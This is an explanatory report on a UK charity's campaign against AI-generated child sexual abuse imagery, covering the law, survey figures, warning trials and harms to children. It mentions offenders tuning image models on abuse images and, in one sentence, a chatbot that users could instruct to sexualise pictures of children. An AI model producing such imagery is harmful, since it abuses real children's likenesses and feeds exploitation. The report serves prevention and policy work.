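# The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's campaign on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

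## The charity, the imagery and UK law

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation is a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. Since late 2023 it has campaigned against AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, meaning sexual images or videos of under-18s made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not a real child appears in them. It tells anyone tempted to look that the imagery is illegal in the UK and harms real children.

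Much of the charity's work is with people who have caused abuse or fear that they might. *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024), a report published by the charity, describes work with men and women who have abused children and young people whose sexual behaviour is harmful, as well as with victims and other relatives. The charity also advises families in which no abuse has taken place. It tries to persuade people to stop, or never to start, partly because there may be too many of them for arrests to deal with. The National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime, estimated that up to 830,000 UK adults pose some degree of sexual risk to children, and the police arrest only a small fraction of those who view and share illegal images.

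The charity does this mainly through Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their own or someone else's sexual behaviour towards children. People can reach advisers through a telephone helpline, live chat or secure email, and the website offers self-help exercises on fantasies, triggers and the excuses people make to themselves. There are also courses for people who have been arrested and a call-back service for people who have not.

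People can use such a service only if they know about it. In 2015, with money from the Home Office, the interior ministry, the charity began a deterrence campaign in the news, on social media and in paid advertisements and short films. Its researchers had worked with arrested offenders to find out what a warning ought to contain, and they settled on four messages:

- viewing sexual images of children is a crime;
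- it causes harm to children;
- it has consequences for you and your family;
- anonymous help to stop is available.

The phase that ran from November 2023 to April 2024 applied these messages to AI images. The third and fourth apply easily enough, but the first two need more argument than they did for photographs, because a generated image, unlike a photograph of abuse, may not record a real crime against a child. Stop It Now's self-help page *Concerned about your online behaviour* warns that people who view drawings and generated images may excuse themselves by thinking that no real child is involved.

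### Three kinds of image

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery does not always involve a real child. An offender may alter an ordinary photograph of a real child, for example by "nudifying" it, which means using software to make a clothed person appear naked. An offender may also generate an entirely new picture in the likeness of a real child, who may be someone the offender knows or a victim whose abuse is already on record. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK body that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed, found one web page with links to models tuned to reproduce 128 named victims, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Images can also be fully synthetic and match no identifiable child.

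Anyone arguing about harm has to distinguish between these types of image, because the way a child comes to be harmed differs for each. The criminal law mostly classifies them by how they look instead.

### Images that look like photographs

In England and Wales the main statute is the Protection of Children Act 1978, which makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994 Parliament extended the Act to pseudo-photographs. The Act defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, produced by computer graphics or in any other way, that "appears to be a photograph". The court treats such an image as showing a child if the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's.

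That definition applies whether or not the child exists. A prosecutor with a realistic generated image has to prove that it looks like a photograph, that it is indecent and that the person in it appears to be under 18. The same section, with the same maximum sentence of ten years, therefore covers a nudified picture of a neighbour's daughter, a new image with a known victim's face and a realistic picture of a child who does not exist.

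Simple possession is a separate offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also covers pseudo-photographs. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they had a legitimate reason for having the image, or that it was sent to them without their asking and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The charity's slogan is about viewing, which is not an element of either offence. The courts have brought most viewing within the law through the word "make". In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a person who deliberately brings an indecent image from a web page onto a computer screen has made a photograph or pseudo-photograph, because the computer produces a copy. The person must know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child, but need not intend to save it. Oddly, viewing therefore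 falls under an offence with a ten-year maximum sentence, although the maximum for possession is five years. Under the sentencing guidelines, judges are to treat simple downloading as possession, which removes most of this anomaly.

The charity states the law too broadly on one point. Stop It Now tells readers that viewing any image of a child for sexual gratification is illegal, even if the child is clothed. The statutory test is whether the image is indecent, and the courts judge that from the image itself (including the child's apparent age), regardless of the viewer's motive. The simplification is understandable for a service trying to keep people well away from offending.

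### Drawings and other non-photographic images

A cartoon does not look like a photograph, so it falls outside the 1978 Act unless someone traced or otherwise derived it from a photograph or pseudo-photograph. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers other cartoons by making it an offence to possess a prohibited image of a child, including an imaginary child.

The test is narrower than indecency. The image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been made solely or principally for sexual arousal. It must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or portray one of a list of sexual acts. The maximum sentence is three years. Because the offence covers only possession, the prosecution has to show that the defendant had control of the image. A saved file easily shows control,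 but a brief look at a website may not, so "viewing" describes the offence less accurately for cartoons than for realistic images.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legislation. For realistic images it leads to the same place.

| Conduct | England and Wales | Northern Ireland | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or distributing a photograph-like image | Protection of Children Act 1978: 10 years | Protection of Children (Northern Ireland) Order 1978: 10 years | Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, section 52: 10 years |
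| Possessing a photograph-like image | Criminal Justice Act 1988: 5 years | Criminal Justice (Evidence, Etc.) (Northern Ireland) Order 1988: 5 years | Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, section 52A: 5 years |
| Possessing a prohibited image | Coroners and Justice Act 2009: 3 years | Coroners and Justice Act 2009: 3 years | No equivalent offence |

The empty cell in the last row matters because Stop It Now says that sexual drawings of children are illegal "in the UK" and cites section 62, which does not make possession an offence in Scotland. The newest legislation, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists section 62 as an existing offence in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland. Scottish law does have an older offence of publishing, selling or distributing obscene material, which can cover a drawing that someone passes on.

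Which offences apply depends largely on how realistic the image looks. Suppose a man in Leeds uses software to generate a sexual scene involving an invented child who resembles no real one, once as a realistic picture and once as a cartoon, and saves both. The realistic picture is a pseudo-photograph, and he faces up to ten years for making it and up to five for possessing it. It is no defence that the child is invented. The cartoon is not an offence under the 1978 Act, but if the scene meets the tests in section 62, he possesses a prohibited image and faces up to three years. If he sends the cartoon to someone else, he may also commit an offence under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. If he did all this in Edinburgh, he would be in the same position for the realistic picture, but the cartoon would not be a prohibited image in law as long as he kept it to himself.

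Most of the AI images that worry the police are realistic. For these, "it is illegal" correctly stated the law throughout the UK in 2023, without any new statute. The UK government also takes the view that an AI-generated image is most likely a pseudo-photograph, and that making, possessing or distributing one was already a crime.

### The tools, and the Act of 2026

In 2024, UK law did not cover the software used to make this imagery. Offenders were further training general-purpose image models on abuse images or on pictures of one particular child, and some were selling the resulting models. Because such a model is not itself a picture, owning one was not an offence, even though producing a single abuse image with it was a serious one. It has been an offence since 2015 to possess a "paedophile manual", a document with advice on sexually abusing children, but the definition of abuse left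 out pseudo-photographs, so guides to generating them were not covered.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in late April 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). The Act defines this as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" illegal images of children, including a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years throughout the UK. The Act also widens the manuals offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to cover advice on creating such images, and gives Scotland a manuals offence of its own.

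The UK government says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to create child sexual abuse imagery. The statute has no general exemption for developers, so that assurance depends on the phrase "made or adapted for use". On an ordinary reading, the phrase excludes a general-purpose model that somebody misuses but plainly covers a version retrained on abuse images. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The statute also provides defences for people investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

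Scottish law differs here too, because the offence covers only tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it also covers tools for making prohibited images. The government's factsheet describes this wider offence as if it applied throughout the UK.

The generator offence did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent. Under the commencement section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State sets the starting date for England and Wales, the Scottish Ministers for Scotland, and the Department of Justice for Northern Ireland, so the three dates may differ. On 25 August 2026 the official legislation website still marked all three versions of the offence, and the changes on manuals, as prospective. In November 2026 Powell's *MOJ circular* summarised a Ministry of Justice notice of newly commenced offences, which did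 not include the generator offence. No source here shows that the offence is in force, but the notice is weak evidence because it dealt with only four sections and the government could have commenced others separately.

A related offence covering nudification tools, easily confused with this one, did start on 29 June 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on it. The offence applies to people who make or supply such tools, not to people who only possess them, and carries a sentence of up to three years. It borrows its definitions from the law on creating fake intimate images, which concerns adults, because a nudified picture of a child was already a pseudo-photograph.

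The last change concerns people trying to prevent the imagery. To find out whether a model's safeguards work, a developer has to try to defeat them, and if the attempt succeeds, the model produces an illegal image. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) said that criminal liability was stopping developers from testing at all, and named AI companies and the IWF as possible authorised testers. The government had first planned to limit the testing power to child sexual abuse material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) wrote that ministers now wanted to extend it to extreme pornography, advice on grooming, and intimate images shared or made without consent.

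This part of the Act has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only lets the Secretary of State make regulations. Those regulations may give a defence to people the Secretary of State authorises, set conditions and fees, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. Until ministers make the regulations and authorise a tester under them, the new power gives no defence to a developer whose test produces an illegal image.

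## The 2024 survey, its press coverage and the effect of warnings

On 15 February 2024, the charity took its AI campaign to the press and released a survey of what the public knew. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *A call to end AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2024), 66% of UK adults were concerned about advances in AI, and 70% were unaware that people were already using it to make sexual images of under-18s. Most (88%) agreed that such images should be illegal, but 40% thought they were legal or did not know whether they were.

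The announcement does not name the pollster or give the question wording, fieldwork dates, sample size or weighting (the adjustment that makes a sample match the population by age, region and so on). The broadcaster Euronews gave the sample size as over 2,500. Another poll from the same month, on AI "undressing" tools, is much easier to check. Whitestone Insight (2024) published its dates, its sample of 1,203 British adults and its full results, and the exact question is in the client's press release, CARE's *8 in 10 brits back ban on ai nudify tools* (2024). It found that 79% agreed that the government should ban websites and apps that simulate sexually explicit content with AI. That is not far from the charity's 88%, although the charity's question was about images rather than tools.

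### Reading the 40%

The 40% combines people who did not know the law with people who thought the images were legal, and the charity has not published the size of each group. The split matters to a campaign meant to deter because someone who is unsure may hold back or look up the law, while someone who believes the images are legal sees no legal reason to avoid them.

The other 60% did not necessarily know the law. Some may have guessed that such images are illegal because they thought they should be. The order of the questions could also have made people less likely to say that the images are illegal, because asking whether something should be illegal may suggest that it is not.

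If the charity put both questions to the same people, between 28% and 40% of respondents wanted a ban without knowing that one existed, and needed only to be told about it. They made up between about a third and just under half of everyone who wanted a ban. The lower figure assumes that the 12% who did not agree that the images should be illegal were all among the 40% who did not know that they already were (88 + 40 − 100 = 28).

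Sampling error is a smaller worry. With a simple random sample of 2,500, the margin of error on a figure of 40% is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 2,500), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 38% and 42%. But few polls use random samples. Most commercial pollsters question volunteers from online panels, who may know more about the internet than other adults. Weighting can correct for age but not easily for knowledge of the internet, and it usually widens the margin. The charity has not said how it found its respondents, so the margin is best treated as at least two points.

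### Coverage and later polls

A week after the launch, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation said in a newsletter, reproduced as NWG Network's *Call to action*, that the campaign had received over 180 pieces of press coverage. Its *Annual report and financial statements 2023/24* (2024) puts the total at 185, but gives the same number for a video launch in April 2023, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Such counts include every outlet that prints the same agency story, and they do not measure how many people at risk of offending read the coverage.

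Some of the coverage simplified the findings. The Independent's *Charity issues AI warning over online child sexual abuse*, which used Press Association copy, said that 40% "did not know that such content was illegal". That wording is defensible, since nobody in the 40% knew, but it doesn't distinguish people who were unsure from those who wrongly believed the content was legal. The same story said that 66% were concerned about AI's impact on children, when the survey figure was for concern about AI in general. The charity's own newsletter described the 40% as people who "didn't know for certain". Euronews reported the two groups separately but wrote that more than 217,000 people had contacted the helpline in 2023, a total that includes users of the online self-help.

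The BBC's *Offenders confused about ethics of AI child sex abuse* focused on people who had called the helpline, some of whom were unsure whether the images were illegal or wrong.

The IWF and the police backed the launch. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technical officer, warned of a possible "landslide" of AI imagery that nobody could tell from real photographs. Ian Critchley, who led on child protection for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that making, viewing or sharing such images was "never victimless" and that the police would find those responsible.

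The 40% figure then appeared in professional guidance. In June 2024 the Centre of expertise on child sexual abuse, which advises social workers, teachers and others, cited it as evidence of confusion about the law. Its *Artificially generated child sexual abuse images* (2024) states both halves of the figure correctly but omits the sample size and any caution about the method.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the legality question since. Several later polls come close:

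- In March 2026 the polling company Savanta questioned 2,204 UK adults, weighted by age, gender, region and social grade. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design, and 78% wanted companies to test for harms before releasing a product.
- Opinium's *Polling Results* include a survey of 2,040 UK adults in February 2026 on how to regulate AI-generated content.
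- Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, asked 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US for their views on sexualised deepfakes.

All of these concern what people want or disapprove of. Someone who wants tighter regulation of AI companies may or may not know that the images are already illegal. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation has also moved on to other subjects. Rayo's *Calls for help to child sexual abuse charity up by a third* describes a poll it commissioned on pornography habits, and in a more recent survey the charity asked people to picture a typical offender.

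The 40% figure therefore comes from a single survey in early 2024, and no follow-up survey shows whether the campaign improved public knowledge. Knowledge may well have changed for other reasons. The Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, for example, describes an outcry in January 2026 over a chatbot that users could instruct to sexualise pictures of women and children.

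### Warnings and behaviour

The charity's first evidence on whether telling people the law changes their behaviour came from its 2015 pilot. Smith reports that an independent evaluation found a 25% rise in calls to the helpline and a fivefold rise in visits to the website. Some users of the self-help pages said they had cut down their internet use, stopped watching pornography or put filters on their devices.

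Calls and visits measure how many people looked for help, not how many stopped offending. Smith mentions no comparison group, so part of the rise might have happened without the campaign. The charity also delivered its four messages together, so it is impossible to separate the effect of "it is a crime" from that of the offer of anonymous help.

A later trial came closer to measuring behaviour. From February 2021, Pornhub, a legal pornography website, showed a warning page to anyone in the UK who searched for any of a list of terms. In March 2022 the IWF, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and the site's owner, Aylo, added a chatbot called reThink to that page. It used prewritten replies to tell people that sexual images of children are illegal and to direct them to Stop It Now. About 80% of those who responded pressed buttons instead of typing. The trial ran until August 2023, and a team led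 from the University of Tasmania evaluated it.

In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues found that the share of searches triggering a warning fell over the project. It was 0.101% in July 2021, when only the warning page was in use, and 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was also running, a fall of about a fifth. When the partners switched the chatbot off for most of July 2023, the share rose to 0.088%. All these differences were statistically significant, and the rise in 2023 is the best sign that the chatbot itself had some effect.

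These results call for caution because the partners had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before they switched the chatbot off. Also, after they switched it back on, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate before the chatbot existed, although this last period was short. The evaluators also had no figures from before the warning page first appeared in February 2021, so they could not measure the effect of the warning alone.

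The trial's best-known result is that one warning was enough in 82% of cases. In the year to April 2023, Scanlan and colleagues counted 2,178,513 sessions with at least one warning, of which 1,784,093 had no second. Smith calls this a powerful finding, but it would be stronger with a comparison group, because many people may type one such search and move on whether or not a warning appears. A session also records one browser on one device rather than one person, so a man who saw the warning, opened a private window and tried again would count as two sessions that ended after one warning. If he went to another website instead, he would count as one.

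Most users stayed on the site. In the 37% of warned sessions that began with a listed search, people made 80% fewer searches than in the other warned sessions but opened a similar number of videos. About 0.15% of warned sessions triggered eight or more warnings.

Far fewer people asked for help. The table compares each recorded response with the 2.8 million times that the warning and chatbot appeared together.

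| Response | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request for details of help | 1,656 | 1 in 1,700 displays |
| Visit to the Stop It Now website through the chatbot | 490 | 1 in 5,700 displays |
| Helpline contact that staff linked to the warning or chatbot | 68 | 1 in 41,000 displays |

These rates understate, by an unknown amount, the share of people who sought help, because one person could see the warning many times. The number of displays is also uncertain. Aylo's analytics recorded 2.2 million, which would make the first rate about 1 in 1,300. Not every search was an attempt to find illegal images, since some of the listed terms were ambiguous. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024) says only that the searches "may potentially be indicative of intent".

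The 68 in the last row were contacts from 46 people, although the charity has described them as callers. Staff could identify only those who mentioned a warning, and some of these people said they had seen it on a different website. Not everyone who made contact wanted to change. Some were frightened that the police were coming, and others wanted the charity to remove the warning from their screen.

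A person can stop searching without calling the helpline, so a low rate of calls does not show that the warnings failed. But requests for help fell faster than searches, and the chatbot's impact dropped most after the first three months. The evaluators suspected that regular users had got used to the message. People also used the chatbot most at about 10pm, but the helpline closed at 9pm or earlier.

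Unlike reThink, an earlier University of Tasmania experiment had a comparison group. According to Smith, the researchers advertised a fake pornography site that promised very young-looking adults. Some people who clicked saw one of seven warnings and others saw none. Every warning reduced the number who went on to the site, and photographs of an arrest, therapeutic wording or a threat of police tracking could also make a significant difference. This is better evidence than reThink's that a warning can cause people to turn back, though the site did not claim to offer illegal images.

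Neither experiment tested AI imagery, and the reThink trial ended before the AI phase of the campaign began. A trial would be needed to show whether the results carry over. Most people who look for photographs of abuse presumably know that they are breaking the law, so they learn little from a reminder. A warning might work better on someone who believes that generated images are legal, because they would learn something from it. But that person may be harder to persuade that a child is harmed, and a warning on a pornography site does not reach people who make images on their own computers. Smith says that independent evaluators assess each phase of the campaign, but gives no results for the AI phase.

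### Contacts with Stop It Now

The charity often cites the number of people who seek its help, which rose by 52% between 2023 and 2025. The number was 217,889 in 2023. It was more than 275,000 in 2024, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *When porn becomes a problem* (2025), and 330,610 in 2025, according to Oak's *Suffolk charity calls for earlier education as online child safety concerns rise* (2026).

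The three totals seem to count the same thing. The 2023 and 2024 totals cover people who used the helpline or the online self-help because of concerns about online sexual behaviour towards children. For 2025, the charity says only that people sought support from Stop It Now, but the Cornish Stuff's *South West Sees Rise in People Seeking Help Over Online Child Abuse* (2026) uses the same definition for the 2025 regional figures.

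Nearly all of these people used the website. The helpline advised 8,774 people in the year to March 2024, including people whose concerns had nothing to do with the internet. The following year it advised 8,435, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2024/25* (2025), although the headline total rose. Over the same period the charity relaunched its websites, and their users rose from 1.3 million to 1.8 million. Warnings on other companies' sites also bring in thousands of people, as the charity has acknowledged, so the total partly depends on how many companies display them.

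The helpline's numbers are a poor guide to demand because it cannot answer everyone. Young, Wefers and George (2025) write in *Trends and insights from a unique helpline preventing child sexual abuse* that just under half of the people who try to call never get through. The 2023/24 accounts suggest the share is lower. That year, 5,410 people failed to get through at the first attempt, and 46% of them (about 2,500) never got through.

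According to a BBC report in February 2024, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation said the number of callers who cited AI images "remains low, but is rising". The charity later said that 34 people raised AI with its helpline between mid-November 2023 and the end of March 2024. That is about 1% of callers in that period, if the year's callers were spread evenly. Twenty-five of the 34 were worried about their own behaviour, and five about a young person who had used AI to offend.

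The charity said in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Full feature-length AI films of child sexual abuse will be ‘inevitable’* (2025) that by July 2025 twice as many people were contacting it about their own use of AI images as in the previous year. It gave no numbers. The Irish Examiner carried a similar statement in January 2026, but it is unclear whether this referred to the same doubling or a second one.

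More contacts could mean that more people are offending, that more people know where to find help, or both. The charity's count of AI-related contacts also starts in November 2023, the month it began campaigning on the subject. Both a successful campaign and a worsening problem would increase the count, so a rise is not by itself evidence of either.

The charity says that 94% of repeat callers had taken the steps they agreed with an adviser, but that figure is self-reported and leaves out people who called only once. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Ottawa are working with the charity to evaluate whether the helpline and self-help pages reduce the risk of online offending. The evaluation began in 2024/25.

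## How the imagery harms real children

When the Lucy Faithfull Foundation took its AI campaign to the press, it said that offenders alter photographs of real children, some of them past victims of abuse who "find themselves victimised again". It also argued that the material makes the sexualisation of children seem normal to viewers. Researchers and the IWF add that the images make it harder for the police to find children who need rescuing.

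### Altered photographs

In the simplest case, someone turns an ordinary photograph of a real child into a sexual image. The child may never have been abused or met the person responsible, but people who know the child can recognise them in the image.

In the UK, some of these children contact Report Remove, a service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Childline, the helpline of the children's charity NSPCC. Under-18s can use it to report sexual images of themselves, and the IWF tries to get illegal ones taken down or block them before they spread. Since 2025, children have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 included suspected fakes, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts found illegal imagery in 268 of the 2026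 reports and in 221 of the 2025 reports.

The monthly rate therefore roughly doubled. But the child decides whether to call an image fake, and "faked" covers older kinds of photo editing as well as AI. Analysts confirm that an image is illegal, not that software made it. Some of the rise may also come from more children hearing about the service. On the other hand, children can't report images they don't know exist.

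Surveys suggest that the problem is much larger than these numbers. Thorn, an American charity that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Among the teenagers, 6% said that somebody had made a "deepfake nude" of them and 10% knew a victim, according to Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The charity's press release, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), gives a higher figure for teenagers who knew a victim. A study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the campaign network ECPAT put the number of child victims at 1.2 million or more in a year, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). That figure must be an estimate scaled up from a sample.

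There is less evidence on how such an image affects the child. Rani Govender of the NSPCC said in August 2026 that children who speak to Childline about fake images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that 84% of survey respondents considered deepfake nudes harmful, with 30% citing emotional distress and 29% damage to reputation. Most of those respondents had never been victims, so the figures largely reflect opinion about harm rather than experience of it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reviewed findings from researchers and child protection bodies, and concluded that it was not yet clear whether victims of AI imagery suffer a distinct pattern of trauma.

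More is known about blackmail. The Independent's *Criminals using AI images to extort children* (2025) describes a scammer who used AI to put a teenage boy's face on a naked body and then demanded money. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion, which found threats with fabricated images in 11% of the reports where tactics could be identified. Young victims of sexual extortion commonly experience shame, helplessness and suicidal thoughts, and researchers have linked some cases to suicide. Much of that research presumably concerns real pictures, but a fake gives a blackmailer the same power over a child who expects friends and family to believe it.

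These effects depend on somebody finding out. Suppose a man nudifies a picture of his neighbour's daughter and keeps it to himself. She feels no shame or fear unless the picture gets out or the police tell her family. He has still used her likeness for sexual purposes and put her at risk, both without her consent. Philosophers disagree about whether something can harm a person who never learns of it, but the charity does not need to settle that question, because the man cannot guarantee that she will never find out.

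Some of the people who make these images are children. By late 2023, schools had sent the UK Safer Internet Centre, a charity, "a small number of reports" of pupils generating indecent images of other children, according to the BBC's *Children making AI-generated child abuse images, says charity*. In Spain that year, more than 20 girls aged between 11 and 17 came forward as victims of a nudifying app. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, 11 boys had made or circulated the pictures. During a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024, more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

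The NSPCC (2024) said most of the children who contacted Childline about AI were victims, but some had sent fakes they had made themselves. It described the numbers as relatively low and did not publish them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say motives include curiosity, arousal, peer pressure, revenge and bullying. A teenager who makes such an image breaks the same law as an adult but may not think of it as abuse. The victim may have to share a classroom with the person who made it.

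### Past victims

Survivors of recorded abuse suffered from the circulation of their images long before AI. People who work in the field call this revictimisation, because each new copy or viewing does further harm after the abuse has ended. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by somebody who had seen the images, and 30% already had been. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of trauma.

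Since 2023 the IWF has documented offenders using AI to turn existing abuse images into new and often more extreme ones, showing events that never took place. One survivor, whom it calls Olivia, suffered sexual abuse between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her 20s, and offenders are circulating AI models tuned on the images of her abuse, so people who have never met her can go on producing new ones. In December 2025 the IWF found 202 custom models on a single dark web forum. Some imitated known victims, while others imitated child actors or no particular child.

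Another survivor, Megan, told the Guardian in 2024 that AI had made her trauma feel ongoing, more than a decade after the abuse. She feared that an altered image could give the false impression that she had enjoyed the abuse.

New images also get around some of the protection that survivors already have. Once analysts assess an abuse image, they can add its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to a list that websites use to recognise and block copies. A newly generated image of the same person has a different hash, so somebody has to find and assess it before websites can block it.

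The IWF says the effect on children is the same whether a camera or software made the image. The Canadian survey cannot establish this because it predates these tools. But the survivors mainly feared that strangers would recognise them and that the images would never go away, and neither fear depends on the image being authentic. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider it almost certain that the known effects of circulating abuse images, including post-traumatic stress, will persist when offenders use AI to produce more of these images. They also suggest that fabricated scenes could distort survivors' memories of what happened, though this remains a hypothesis.

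### The search for children who need rescue

When the police find a realistic image of abuse, they may have to work out whether the child is real and, if so, where they are. Officers may spend days searching for a child who does not exist, and a real child may stay with an abuser if officers mistake a photograph for a synthetic image. AI editing of genuine abuse images can also remove details that would have helped to locate the child.

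Labels would help, but many technology companies send suspected abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house in the US, without indicating whether AI was involved. One reason, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues call understandable, is that a child in immediate danger may have to wait for help if a company wrongly labels a real photograph as AI-generated.

Defendants may also claim that a genuine image is AI-generated. In the UK, this is little help against a charge of making or possessing the image, because pseudo-photographs are illegal too. It could matter more if the prosecution relies on the image to prove that the defendant abused a child in person. The Internet Watch Foundation says such arguments are limited at present.

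Most of this is practitioners' testimony and reasoning about how investigations work. Ó Ciardha and colleagues don't estimate the hours lost or the rescues delayed. The workload is large. Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency told the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) that the agency and the police safeguard over 1,200 children a month in relation to online sexual abuse. AI accounted for only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. That share understates the burden on investigators so far, because they may now have doubts about any realistic picture of a child they cannot identify.

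### What the IWF has counted

The main figure from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) for 2025 is 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, 14% more than in 2024. In October 2026, the IWF announced in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the half-year figure as 6,310, which is lower than 8,029 because it appears to cover only still images. The table's 2024 figures come from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and most of its 2025 figures come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

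| Realistic AI imagery | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | – |

The rate of growth depends on the measure. In 2025 the number of reports rose by 154% but the number of items by only 14%, because one report can cover a web page with many pictures. Still images fell by about a third that year, while videos rose more than 260-fold. The rise in 2026 therefore starts from a low year. The half-year figure for 2026 is still below the total for 2024, although at the same pace 2026 would end far above it.

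The table leaves out prohibited images such as cartoons, of which the IWF counted 581 in 2024 and 82 in 2025. Including them reduces the 2025 rise in the total from 14% to 6%. Some figures also differ slightly, which may be because the IWF revised its data. For example, Pandey gives a 2025 total of 4,512 still images, which makes the increase 40%, while the annual data's total of 4,586 would make it 38%.

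None of these figures measures how much imagery exists. Desmarais (2026) explains in *'Infinite violations'* that analysts cannot see behind payment walls or into encrypted services. They also cannot see what people keep on their own computers. The totals also depend on where analysts look. In 2023 the IWF processed only 51 reports with criminal AI imagery, but a separate study found over 20,000 suspected AI images on one dark web forum in a month. Most of those were legal, and the 51 reports did not include them.

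IWF analysts record an image as AI-generated only if the source or the file's metadata indicates it, so they probably count an unknown number of convincing fakes as photographs. The totals also don't measure how many children suffer, because the same child can appear in many images and the 8,029 items include pictures of both real children and children who do not exist.

### A child who does not exist

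A fully synthetic image that resembles no identifiable child is the hardest case for the charity, because no child can recognise herself in it or be blackmailed with it. In 2018, before today's image generators, the philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested that making and using such material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that real children may still be involved through the data used to train the model.

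Researchers found links to abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned pictures, and developers had trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal material. The dataset's owners have since removed the links they knew of, but the older models remain available. Offenders have also deliberately trained models on abuse images. A survivor could reasonably object to anyone using the record of her abuse to train a model, even if its pictures look nothing like her.

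That objection is strong against a model that offenders have tuned on abuse images, and weaker against a general model whose training data included a few such images among billions of others. It fails against a model trained on none, which can sometimes still produce this imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation argues more broadly that generators learn from real children's faces and bodies. But this is equally true of a generated picture of a child at a birthday party, so it cannot by itself explain what is harmful about a sexual one.

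The burden on investigators still applies when the child is invented, and may be heavier. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts often know that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. They have no such clue when the child is invented. However, this harm occurs only if the image is realistic and reaches somebody who has to investigate it, so cartoons do not cause it.

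Offenders can also show synthetic images to real children while grooming them, to make sexual activity seem ordinary. The child who sees the image is then a victim of how the offender uses it, even though the child depicted does not exist.

Suppose a man uses a model trained without abuse images to generate a realistic image of an invented child. He shows it to nobody, and the police never find it. He has committed a crime, but no real child is depicted, no survivor's images were used and no police time was wasted. The image could harm a real child only by changing what he wants, what he thinks is acceptable or what he does next.

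## Whether viewing normalises abuse and leads to further offending

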